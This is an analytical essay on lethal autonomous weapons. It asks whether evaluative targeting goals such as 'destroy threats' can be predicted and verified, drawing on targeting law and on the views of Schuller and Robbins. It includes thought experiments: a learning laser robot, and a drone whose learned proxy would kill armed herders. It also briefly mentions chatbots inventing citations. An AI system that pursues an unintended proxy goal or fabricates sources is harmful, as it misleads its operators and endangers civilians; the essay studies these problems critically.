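# Evaluative goals in lethal autonomous weapons: whether target judgement can be predicted and verified

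## Autonomous weapons and the law of targeting

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have relied on simple ones since around 1980, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. The ordinary law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, and for more than a decade governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether the weapons also need special rules. Much of the dispute is about how well the people who launch such a weapon can know in advance what it will attack. That depends on both the machinery and the order they give it.

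An engineer can turn the order "destroy radars of this type" into a list of radio frequencies and pulse patterns, and an inspector who finds the wreckage can tell whether the weapon hit a radar of that type. There is no such list for the order "destroy threats to the convoy". A truck speeding towards the convoy may hold a bomb, or a family who have not noticed the soldiers. Whether it is a threat depends on what the driver intends and on how much risk the commander will accept. A weapon that carries out this order alone has to make that judgement from sensor readings. Before launching it, can people predict whom it will attack, and verify that it will attack the right targets and spare everyone else?

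### Which weapons count as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition covers weapons that an operator watches and can override. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. It adds that, because readings from the surroundings trigger each strike, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

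Neither definition requires advanced technology. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the American categories depend mainly on what the human operator does and much less on how sophisticated the weapon is. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon excludes mines from its directive. Britain once used a much narrower definition. According to Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Ministry of Defence in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and then announced that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any. They think the definition served a political aim, and the ministry softened it in 2022. Still, the old British definition fits the convoy order rather well, while the looser American one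 covers both orders.

The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons matters in practice. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous because the crew picks the ship or aircraft and the missile only steers toward it. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. A weapon sent to destroy radars of a certain type is therefore autonomous, because nobody has selected the particular radar it will hit.

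Those American definitions date from January 2023. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The official wording may therefore change soon or may already have changed.

Armies also use what lawyers call decision-support systems, software that helps people choose targets but does not itself attack them. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly compares telephone, image and location data before suggesting a target, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by whether they apply physical force.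 At least one human decision comes between a decision-support system's output and any attack, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes the target itself, so weapons law applies to it. The distinction is less clear in practice. Sari concedes that some of these tools may leave the operator with little to do but confirm, and an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is not obviously exercising more judgement than one who launched an autonomous weapon an hour ago.

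### How a target profile works

An autonomous weapon finds targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. Someone loads the profile before launch. The sensors measure physical quantities such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions, and the profile for one kind of military vehicle might combine its outline, infrared signature and speed. The weapon scans its area and attacks when something it detects matches the profile closely enough.

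The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that can circle over an area while it searches for a target. Its crew launches it into an area they have defined beforehand, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Sari compares this with ordinary NATO practice. In a planned NATO operation, staff officers put a possible target on a list, check the intelligence behind it, review whether it is a lawful military objective and approve it. The crew then has to identify it positively just before the attack. With the Harpy, a signature match serves as the identification and also replaces validation and approval of the individual radar. The legal judgement was made earlier, when someone concluded that any emitter with one of these signatures, anywhere in the area and at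 any time during the flight, would be a lawful target.

Phalanx works at much closer range. It is a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles and aircraft, which the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. It does not evaluate threats in the sense that the convoy order requires. Speed and course define a threat well enough in open water, where something small and very fast that is heading straight for the ship is very likely to be a missile. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, gives direction and speed as examples of what determines whether Israel's Iron Dome fires at an object its radar has found. According to Sari, British officials made a similar point in 2018 when they said that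 Phalanx detects targets by parameters its controller has specified and does not select them by its own reasoning. Engineers can replace the word "threat" with measurements because so little else at sea looks like a missile, but that substitution would fail on a road full of refugees.

### What is in service now

Most autonomous weapons in use today attack a few kinds of object, which an ICRC paper (first published in October 2025 and since revised) lists as missiles and other projectiles, military radars, and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in one place. Human operators supervise almost all of the weapons in real time and can intervene. Landmines are an exception because armies have used them with far fewer restraints, and the results led states to ban or restrict them by treaty.

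These restraints are loosening. The ICRC says militaries are building AI into targeting, developing swarms, and widening both the range of targets and the situations of use, and it gives loitering munitions as an example. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The same report attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones, but that estimate includes drones that people fly remotely and does not show how many select their own targets.

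There is little evidence of weapons that select human targets on their own. The usual example is the Turkish-made Kargu-2. A United Nations panel of experts reported that it was used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and credited it with a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that the panel's account, even if accurate, does not establish that the drone developed and validated targets on board. In Sari's assessment, no existing system automates all of target selection, even at headquarters, where far more computing power and intelligence are available. Weapons that can carry out the radar order have existed for decades, but neither Sari nor the ICRC describes a proven weapon that can carry out the convoy order on land and among civilians.

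### The rules of targeting

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a match with a target profile does not by itself make an attack lawful. An attack must satisfy several rules, which states set out in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These rules also largely bind states outside the treaty, as customary law. The ICRC insists that people must apply the rules and remain accountable for the result, whatever technical tasks they leave to machines.

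Distinction is the rule that attackers may direct attacks only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars usually qualify by their nature. A hotel may qualify while troops are sleeping in it, and a bridge may qualify when enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers and then went back to purely civilian use. The bus could look the same from the air throughout. For this reason the ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons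 to objects that are military by nature.

People are harder to classify than objects. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he wants to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may lawfully attack him during the theft if he means to help the enemy. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

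It is also unlawful to attack combatants who are surrendering, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless; the legal term is *hors de combat*, out of the fight. A combatant's status can change within seconds, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. France and Belgium, among others, take a white flag to mean surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC warns that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it and shoot. It adds that using anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender may, depending on how they are used, violate the separate ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

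Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack and include reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital of losing its electricity. The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage. Destroying a tank on the morning of a battle may justify a risk to bystanders that destroying an identical tank a week later might not, because the tank matters less by then.

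Precautions in attack put these rules into practice. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. Sari points out that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so the check on the target has to come first. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to think through all these steps for targets that nobody has yet identified, and lawyers disagree about how much of this the commander can finish before launch.

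Under the radar order, the commander can make much of the legal judgement before launch, because enemy military radars stay military from one hour to the next. He must still consider proportionality, since a radar may be beside a school. Under the convoy order, he can settle hardly anything at launch, because whether a truck is a lawful target, and how much military advantage its destruction would bring, depend on facts that arise only when the truck appears.

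### Three senses of verification

"Verification" has three meanings in this debate. Arms-control negotiators use it to mean checking that states are keeping a treaty, for example through inspections. That matters for whether states could enforce a ban, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can check a weapon's target judgement, which is the decision that it may and should attack a particular person or object at that moment.

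System verification means checking, before use, that a weapon meets its specification. Engineers pair it with validation, which means considering whether the specification was right. The U.S. Department of Defense requires both for hardware and software, along with realistic tests, to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against enemies who adapt. Target verification is the first legal precaution in an attack, and it requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Commanders must do this during the war, perhaps years after engineers verified the system at a test range.

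A weapon can pass its technical tests even though the commander using it has not verified that its targets are lawful. Suppose it meets its specification by recognising, almost perfectly, a model of utility truck that enemy soldiers drive. If fleeing civilians drive similar trucks in the same district, a commander who relies on the match has not verified that his targets are lawful. A commander can also watch a lawful target for days and then attack it with a badly tested weapon.

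Autonomy nevertheless links the two checks. When nobody and nothing checks the target after the weapon matches it, the attacker's confidence depends on prior knowledge of the area and on the tests behind that match. Those tests need a specification. Engineers can write one for the radar order and count misses and false alarms against it, but for the convoy order someone must first define a threat in terms that a test team can score.

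## Goals that describe a target and goals that evaluate one

An order to destroy radars of a certain type sets a descriptive goal, because people can check by observation or measurement whether the weapon fulfilled it. An order to destroy threats to a convoy sets an evaluative goal, because whether the weapon fulfilled it depends on a moral, legal or practical judgement. Two inspectors might agree on what a destroyed truck was carrying, how fast it was going and who was driving, but still disagree about whether it was enough of a threat to justify destroying it.

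A goal can depend on facts that are hard to get without being evaluative. It is difficult to find out which navy owns a submerged submarine, for example, but finding out settles the question. Suppose a perfect sensor recorded everything about a scene, including what is under a truck's tarpaulin and what the driver intends. If informed and honest people would still disagree after studying the record, they disagree about a value or a standard, and a better sensor would not resolve that.

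"Evaluative goal" is an umbrella term for categories that differ slightly between writers. The philosopher Scott Robbins writes about evaluative decisions, evaluative outputs and value judgements. Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval War College's centre for international law, writes about subjective standards and goals that are hard to state as numbers.

### Labels that describe and labels that judge

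*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of label that a program might attach to a photograph of a man. "Man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive. "Bad" is what philosophers call a thin evaluative term, which condemns the man without describing him. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluative terms, which both describe and condemn. In Robbins's example, calling someone suspicious might mean that he is alone, wearing a ski mask, loitering and biting his fingernails, and also that this is bad.

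Thick terms such as "suspicious" also evaluate, though they are easy to mistake for pure descriptions. A camera can detect a man's ski mask, but not whether the mask is a reason to suspect him, which it would not be on a ski slope. Somebody has to decide which features justify the term. Robbins describes a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about suspicious people. If a resident's only reason is that the person is black, the label is unjustified and the resident should be held responsible for using it. When an opaque program applies the same label, people lose control over the reasons for it. Robbins would therefore have the program report "loitering" and "solitary", which a person can verify, and let that person decide whether the man is suspicious.

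His doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021), applies the idea to armed force. It suggests that people keep control over machines partly by restricting them to outputs that are not value judgements. He thinks a machine could suitably help humans look for targets by finding groups of people with weapons, because anyone can look at the same image and see whether the people are armed. His later article, *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), opposes delegating evaluative outputs to machines in general, arguing in part that nobody can say how effective a machine is at producing them.

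Robbins also separates a machine's function from its outputs, and says it would matter a great deal whether an algorithm's function was "detect terrorists" or "detect and kill terrorists". An autonomous weapon detects in order to strike. If it fires at everyone it labels "armed", the label works as a judgement that armed people in that area may be attacked, even though the word is descriptive. Robbins reserves that judgement for people, but after launch no person is there to make it between the label and the shot, so someone has to make it beforehand for everyone who will match the label.

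### Goals that can be stated as numbers

Schuller (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, approaches the subject through the legal review of new weapons. A reviewer needs a standard to judge the weapon's performance against, and Schuller argues that for the foreseeable future AI will need such standards in numerical form. "Do not kill more than five civilians" meets this requirement, unlike "do the right thing". A programmer could choose quantities that roughly track the right thing, but Schuller calls these numerical proxies, which are measurable features that people use in place of the property that matters.

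Schuller illustrates the difficulty with YouTube. On his account, its search engine aims to make users click on as many videos as possible, which engineers can measure by counting clicks. Suppose the company told them instead to show users what they *should* see, and they tried to steer someone who types "white power forever" towards films against xenophobia. To judge whether this had worked, they could check whether such searches become rarer, but he points out that this would not show that the underlying problem had gone away. Some of the same people may have learned to search elsewhere.

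Proxies often work well, as speed and course do for the Phalanx gun at sea. But a proxy is only as reliable as its connection with the property it stands for, and that connection can hold in one place and fail in another. A proxy can also pick out things that lack the property or miss things that have it.

Schuller would reject Robbins's picture of a machine that evaluates. "There is no such thing as subjective AI", he writes. He says a program values achieving its goal no more than a sewing machine values the clothes. On his account, people have values and give the machine a number to pursue. Both writers deny that machines can be morally accountable, but Schuller thinks proxies could suffice in some situations, while Robbins does not want machines to produce evaluative labels at all.

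In the example of the five civilians, Schuller sets aside the question of whether the weapon can tell who is a civilian, but that is most of the difficulty. The weapon has to count people with a certain legal status, so a goal can be numerical and still depend on a legal judgement. A limit of five is also different from the proportionality rule, under which five deaths might be excessive in an attack on one foot soldier and lawful in an attack on an army headquarters.

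### The submarine hunter

One of Schuller's two imaginary weapons is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines during a war between states. It intercepts signals, listens for acoustic signatures, follows how a contact manoeuvres, and rules out sea life and friendly vessels. From this it calculates a percentage certainty that the contact is an enemy submarine, and it attacks if the figure is above a cutoff that people have set. Its designers can add hard rules that stop the attack, for example when the enemy submarine is in a harbour or close to an unidentified vessel.

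He thinks such a weapon might reasonably comply with the rule of distinction. Its evidence consists of measurements, and few civilians are at the depths where military submarines operate, so a mistake is less likely to kill any. He also thinks that human supervision would handicap the weapon. A crew makes noise, limits how deep the boat can dive and needs fresh supplies, and a boat that does not have to communicate is quieter still. The hunter would therefore work alone, and its choice of targets would depend entirely on the classification and the cutoff.

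Schuller does not say how people should choose the cutoff, but it depends on how much worse it would be to sink the wrong vessel than to let an enemy submarine escape. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is an enemy submarine. If sinking the wrong vessel would be nine times as bad, attacking is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means a *p* above 90%. If it would be ninety-nine times as bad, the cutoff rises to 99%. The sonar and the software can estimate *p*, but people have to choose the nine or the ninety-nine. So even this descriptive goal depends on an evaluation, which people make once, in port, and record as a single figure that others can read and dispute.

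Schuller's list of things to rule out in the example omits neutral countries' submarines, some of which may be the same model as the enemy's. This is a serious practical problem, but it is a factual one, and better recordings of individual submarines would reduce it.

### Surrender Bot

The other weapon, Surrender Bot, is a robot for fighting inside buildings. It carries a laser that cuts through body armour, and it goes in ahead of the soldiers. The country that built it wants an efficient victory with as few enemy dead as possible, which should make reconciliation easier after the war. Its designers train it in a laboratory to learn which uses of the laser are most effective at making enemies surrender, and it keeps learning in battle. Its operators do not know in advance which soldiers it will shoot or where on the body it will aim.

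In Schuller's story, the weapon succeeds. It cuts off some soldiers' legs and kills others instantly with a shot to the forehead. If it finds a leader, it usually kills him first. It wounds some men so that their screams will persuade those nearby to give up. Hard rules stop it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

Anyone can count surrenders and enemy dead, so Surrender Bot's main goal is as numerical as the submarine hunter's, and by those numbers it is an excellent weapon. But the numbers don't measure whether it obeys the ban on causing unnecessary suffering. Schuller doubts that anyone can state this ban as a quantity, because people disagree about it even when they know all the facts. Suppose a soldier bayonets an enemy and then twists the blade. Even with data from a perfect sensor, people would disagree about the twist. Some would call it needless cruelty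 to a man who is probably out of the fight already. Others would say that she may lawfully keep attacking until he is dead, unless he surrenders or is clearly *hors de combat*, and that the twist helps make the wound fatal.

The designers could try to list the forbidden acts. They would have to rule out blinding, which a treaty bans, and then decide whether to forbid injuries to the kneecaps, the genitals and every other part of the body a laser can harm. Schuller says they must assume that the robot may do anything they have not forbidden, since it has no decency or common sense. It might learn to shoot weapons out of people's hands, which would be good, or to slice small pieces off the people themselves. It would be simpler to let the robot only kill instantly or wait. That avoids the question of suffering, but it also removes most of the military value of a learning machine, and the robot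 would probably kill more people.

Schuller considers it harder to judge whether an enemy's suffering is unnecessary than to judge proportionality, because there is no established benchmark to weigh the suffering against. The severity of the suffering alone does not determine whether it is lawful.

The comparison between the two weapons is less persuasive than it might be because they differ in more than their goals. The submarine hunter works in nearly empty water with a fixed cutoff, while Surrender Bot works in crowded rooms and keeps changing its behaviour. A submarine hunter that kept learning in battle would be more worrying too. Both cases are also thought experiments, so they provide no measurements of how any weapon behaves. Schuller himself resists the conclusion that armies should use AI only where everything is easy to quantify, because that might cancel the military advantage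 of having it.

### From radar signals to excessive harm

Most target descriptions fall somewhere between a sonar reading and a judgement about suffering. A radar signal is at the measurable end, because comparing it with a stored signature takes no interpretation. Someone still has to establish that this kind of radar belongs to the enemy and consider who else is near it. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) makes a similar point about older defensive systems, whose target profiles cover only munitions in the sky. Because these profiles are so simple, the operator is more likely to understand what might make the weapon fire.

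The weapon has to infer a tank's model from its shape, heat or sound. It can make mistakes, and mud, nets or a decoy will cause more of them, but anyone with a clear photograph and a reference book can check the answer. The photograph may not show whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, for example. It also may not show that the crew have decided to surrender and are about to climb out.

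A sensor can detect that someone is holding a rifle, which is the kind of output Robbins thinks people can verify. But being armed is only a proxy for being a combatant, and not everyone with a rifle is a lawful target. He may be an enemy soldier, a policeman, or a farmer guarding his sheep. A weapon that targets armed people would also miss an enemy officer who carries only a radio, although he is normally a lawful target.

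Under the ICRC guidance, a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities only if an act meets all three of the conditions it calls threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains them in plainer words. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill people or destroy objects that the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, in one step, for instance as an integral part of a specific operation. And it must be designed to support one party to the detriment of another. A camera may show a man burying something beside a road at night, but it will probably not show whether the object is a mine or a water pipe. Even when it does, someone has to apply the three conditions to what he is doing.

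Hostile intent is further from what a sensor can measure. The weapon can detect that a truck is accelerating, that it has passed a warning sign, or that a man has raised a gun barrel. It has to infer intent from this evidence, and a frightened driver may do all the same things. Someone must also decide how strong the evidence must be before soldiers may act on it.

The test of definite military advantage depends on facts that may be far from the target. A drone can photograph a bridge and count the tanks approaching it, but the advantage of destroying the bridge depends on what the enemy would do without it and what the attacker plans to do next. If the attacker's own troops need to cross tomorrow, he may gain more by leaving it intact. An officer could load the plan into the weapon before launch, but plans change, and someone would still have to judge whether the expected gain was definite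 enough.

"Excessive" harm is at the far end. A sensor can count the people in a courtyard, and software can estimate how many of them a bomb would kill, but neither can determine how many deaths a military gain justifies. Schuller says most military leaders would agree that nobody may bomb an orphanage to kill one foot soldier on its roof. He adds that an army which refused every attack that might kill a civilian would lose. People disagree about the cases in between. Schuller says they have not agreed where to put the line, and had less need to while commanders made the decision and outsiders rarely questioned it, but he does not rule out a standard. If states agreed on a number, a machine could apply it, but choosing the number would be a value judgement that no measurement could prove right.

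### Whether distinction is a question of fact

Schuller treats distinction as a question of fact. He says an underwater object either is an enemy submarine or is not. He argues that the question is also "binary" in fighting on land, and that only clutter and ambiguous human behaviour complicate it. If he is right, better sensors and more computing power should eventually be enough to answer it.

Many critics of autonomous weapons share part of this view. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which defends the weapons, summarises one of their objections as the claim that machines cannot recognise the subtle cues that separate civilians from combatants, or active combatants from those trying to surrender. Critics who raise this objection about perception assume that the cues exist and that a good enough observer could read them, so engineers may reasonably hope to answer it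 one day.

Hostile intent fits Schuller's view in the sense that the driver of the truck either means to attack the convoy or does not, and a perfect sensor would detect which. But intent is a poor descriptive goal for a real weapon, because nobody can observe it before the attack and often nobody can establish it afterwards. The commander needs a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Setting that rule means weighing the lives of soldiers against the lives of people in trucks, just as setting the submarine hunter's cutoff means weighing one mistake against another.

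Surrender fits less well. According to *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons regulation, the law protects anyone who "has clearly expressed an intention to surrender". A perfect record of a soldier's movements and thoughts would show that he meant to give up, but someone would still have to judge whether a half-raised arm in smoke expressed this clearly. States do not agree on what a white flag means. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) treats recognising surrender as a hard problem for robots, and perception is one of the difficulties it discusses. Perception probably accounts for most errors in practice, but a robot with perfect eyesight would still need a convention about which gestures count and a standard for how clear they must be.

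Direct participation is the clearest exception. Suppose everyone knows that a woman makes bombs in a workshop for fighters who have not yet decided where to use them. Under the test that Every Casualty describes, she probably keeps her protection from direct attack, because the harm will come from unspecified future operations. But Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that the ICRC's analysis favours humanitarian concerns too heavily over military necessity and recognises too few acts as participation. A lawyer who shares that objection might well count her as a target. The lawyers agree on the facts but disagree about the standard, so a weapon that gets her case "right" has only followed the standard its programmers chose.

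All these questions have yes-or-no answers, which means that somebody has to decide them, but not that facts alone will settle them. The question of whether harm is excessive also has a yes-or-no answer, because an attack is in the end either lawful or unlawful. Schuller's argument therefore holds for submarines, most objects that are military by nature, and uniformed soldiers who are plainly still fighting, but it fails for some of the people whom the law makes hardest to classify.

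### Where a descriptive profile puts the judgement

One could reply that descriptive goals also involve evaluation. Even with the Harpy, the person who approved the list of radar signatures made a value judgement.

This is correct, but the distinction is still useful. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) proposes that people should make all the moral decisions, though machines may carry out decisions that humans have "premade". A target profile is a premade decision. Whoever writes the profile can say what the weapon is to look for and why, a lawyer can object to it before launch, and a court can ask about it afterwards. If the order is to attack whoever is hostile, nobody has said which features should count, so that choice is left to the weapon. Robbins objected to the label "suspicious" because people lose control over this choice.

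The paper also describes a spectrum between carrying out a moral decision and making one. Its principle is stricter than it looks, because it rules out autonomous behaviour that merely influences the outcome of a moral decision. Suppose a Harpy with one warhead finds two matching radars, one in a field and the other beside a school. Whichever radar it attacks, its search pattern has affected who dies. The person who approved the profile arguably made the decision in advance if they considered such cases and accepted an attack on either radar, but they made no decision about the school if it never occurred to anyone that a radar might be beside one.

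A descriptive profile can also be appalling. People can check "any adult male carrying a long object" quite well against photographs, but a weapon that attacked everyone who matched it would kill farmers carrying hoes. Testers could still report excellent accuracy, because the fault would be in the human judgement that matching people were lawful targets, which is a failure of validation. But someone can at least read the profile and reject it.

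Whoever writes the profile must decide in advance what the weapon will attack, without knowing what it will find. This matters little for enemy radars. The commander of the convoy could also decide in advance, by replacing "threats" with "any vehicle that comes within 100 metres at more than 60 kilometres an hour". This goal would be descriptive, and an engineer could build and test a weapon to carry it out. But the commander would also have decided to kill the family who have not noticed the soldiers, if they are driving fast.

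## Why evaluative goals make behaviour hard to predict

The weapon may kill an innocent family under the speed rule for the convoy, but anyone who reads the rule can foresee that. Before launch, an officer can raise the speed threshold, put up a roadblock or cancel the attack. If he orders the weapon to destroy threats instead, he may be unable to predict whether it will fire at the family. Critics of evaluative goals argue that this uncertainty is hard to remove, even when the weapon has passed every test.

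### What there is to predict

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their definition covers correct results as well as mistakes. They warn that even a system designed without errors may produce "formally correct (but unwanted)" results that nobody could have foreseen at launch.

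Predictions about a weapon's behaviour can be more or less detailed. A commander may want to know the overall error rate, meaning the share of attacks that hit people or objects the weapon should have spared. He may also want to know which kinds of people it will attack, or whether it will attack a particular man crossing a bridge. He could know the overall error rate without being able to predict any individual attack, just as a casino owner knows roughly what share of the bets a roulette wheel will earn in a year but not where the next ball will land.

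Technical predictability also differs from operational predictability. A weapon is technically predictable if it performs as consistently in use as it did in tests. It is operationally predictable if its users can foresee what it will do on a particular mission, which also depends on the conditions there. Even if a Harpy works exactly as it did in tests, its crew may not know which radar it will hit, because they do not know which radars the enemy will switch on, though they do know that the target's signature will be in the weapon's library.

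Predictability is different from good performance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which introduces predictable AI as a young field of research, argues that people should be able to anticipate an AI system's performance and safety, and that this should take priority over performance itself. Suppose one radar-hunting weapon misses 10% of its targets, always because they are under trees, while another misses 2% for unknown reasons. The first weapon misses more often, but a commander can predict when it will miss and plan accordingly.

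No real weapon is likely to be perfectly predictable or perfectly unpredictable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe predictability as a spectrum and point out that a machine's hardware and software limit what it can do even when it surprises its owners. For example, a drone with one small warhead and twenty minutes of battery can do only limited harm. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. They also cite mathematical proofs, going back to the 1950s, that no general method can predict what every program will do. These proofs apply whatever the goal is, and they do not rule out checking a particular simple program, so they are a weak reason to worry about evaluative goals especially.

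Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, pairs predictability with understandability: AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. The Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* connects understandability with the user's ability to form a mental model of the machine. People can predict what something will do without understanding why, as sailors did when they relied on the compass for centuries before anyone could explain the earth's magnetism. But understanding matters most where a weapon has not been tried. An engineer who knows why it fires can work out what it will do there, rather than having to hope that the new place is like those where it has been observed.

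### The argument in steps

The argument against evaluative goals combines Robbins's worry about hidden reasons with Schuller's account of proxies. It goes like this:

1. An evaluative order does not state which measurable features make someone a target, so the weapon has to work with a proxy somewhere inside its software.
2. Many different proxies give the same answers in all the test cases.
3. Those proxies give different answers in some conditions that the tests left out.
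4. Battlefields keep supplying such conditions.
5. So people who know only the order and the test results cannot say in advance whom the weapon will attack.

The claim about proxies holds because sensors do not measure hostility directly. An infrared camera records only the brightness of each point in a picture. To fire at hostile people, the weapon's software has to use those values to classify each person as hostile or not, based on features such as shape, movement and who is standing near whom. The argument applies when the features come from a training process, because then it may be that nobody knows what they are. If a designer chooses the features by hand, as the convoy's commander did with speed and distance, the goal becomes descriptive and the argument does not apply.

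Chatbots that invent scholarly sources are a familiar example. According to the Modern War Institute article, such a program does not understand the goal of research but has learned what a citation looks like. In published work, text that looks like a citation usually refers to a real source, so an invented one is easy to miss until somebody tries to find it.

Newer AI models can discuss at length what people mean by "hostile", and they would probably use better criteria than a simple image classifier. But they have learned from writing in which people disagree about what counts as hostile, and the order "attack whoever is hostile" does not specify which view to apply. The commander would still have to find out which criterion the weapon uses when deciding whether to fire.

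### Armed herders

Suppose an army trains a drone to attack hostile people in a valley, using video that its analysts have labelled. All the hostile people in the video are armed adults who belong to a fighting unit, and everyone else is an unarmed villager. The trained software might fire at armed adults, or it might fire at members of a fighting unit, recognising them by how they space themselves out, share vehicles and take turns keeping watch. Testers then try the drone on 1,000 more scenes from the same source, and it gets them all right, as it would have with either criterion.

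This results from how developers test such software. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) explains that developers commonly split one set of data at random, then use one part for training and the other for testing. A random split makes the two parts alike, so a proxy that works in one part will usually work in the other.

Then the drone flies to a village where herders carry rifles against wolves and cattle thieves.

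| Person | Criterion "armed adult" | Criterion "member of a fighting unit" | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed fighter with his unit | attack | attack | yes |
| Unarmed villager | spare | spare | yes |
| Armed herder | attack | spare | no |
| The unit's unarmed radio operator | spare | attack | no |

Suppose the village contains six armed herders, three armed fighters and the fighters' unarmed radio operator. A drone that fires at armed adults will attack nine people, six of them herders, while one that fires at members of a fighting unit will attack only the three fighters and their radio operator. The order and the test results are the same in both cases, so the officer who launches the drone cannot tell from them whom it will attack.

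The drone that kills the herders has not malfunctioned. In the sense that Taddeo and colleagues describe, its results are formally correct and unwanted.

A good tester would film some armed herders, which would expose the first criterion. But even in the small table, four criteria fit the original tests, because the software might also require both features or accept either one. The number grows very quickly with more features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a person is running or is near a vehicle, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the tests cover 1,000 of these, 24 remain, and a criterion could count each of them as a target or not. That leaves 2²⁴ criteria, nearly 17 million, that agree on every test but differ on the untested combinations.

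Training favours some criteria over others, often simple ones, so the drone has not ended up with one of the 17 million at random. Many of the leftover combinations may also be rare or absurd. But a simpler criterion can still be the wrong one. "Armed adult" is simpler than "member of a fighting unit", and a drone that used it would kill the herders.

If engineers could read the goal "armed adult" in the software, they would foresee the trouble without filming anyone, but they often cannot read the goals of trained systems. *Peering Inside Black Box*, in the Australian defence publication The Forge, raises the question of whether a commander should act when an AI model rates a vehicle as likely to be hostile and nobody can explain why. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the related question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating (telling lawful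 targets from unlawful ones) if nobody can explain its outcome. The drone that looks for fighting units does discriminate correctly in the village, but its owners were lucky, because they had no more reason to expect correct discrimination than the other drone's owners did.

### Extrapolating to new situations

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering two ways to program a weapon. A programmer could specify the right response to every situation the weapon might meet, but no programmer has enough foreknowledge to do that. Or she could train the weapon on general scenarios with correct responses and let it extrapolate, which Bellaby calls a best guess. He says that the further a situation is from the known ones, the more likely the response is to diverge from what people expect or can justify.

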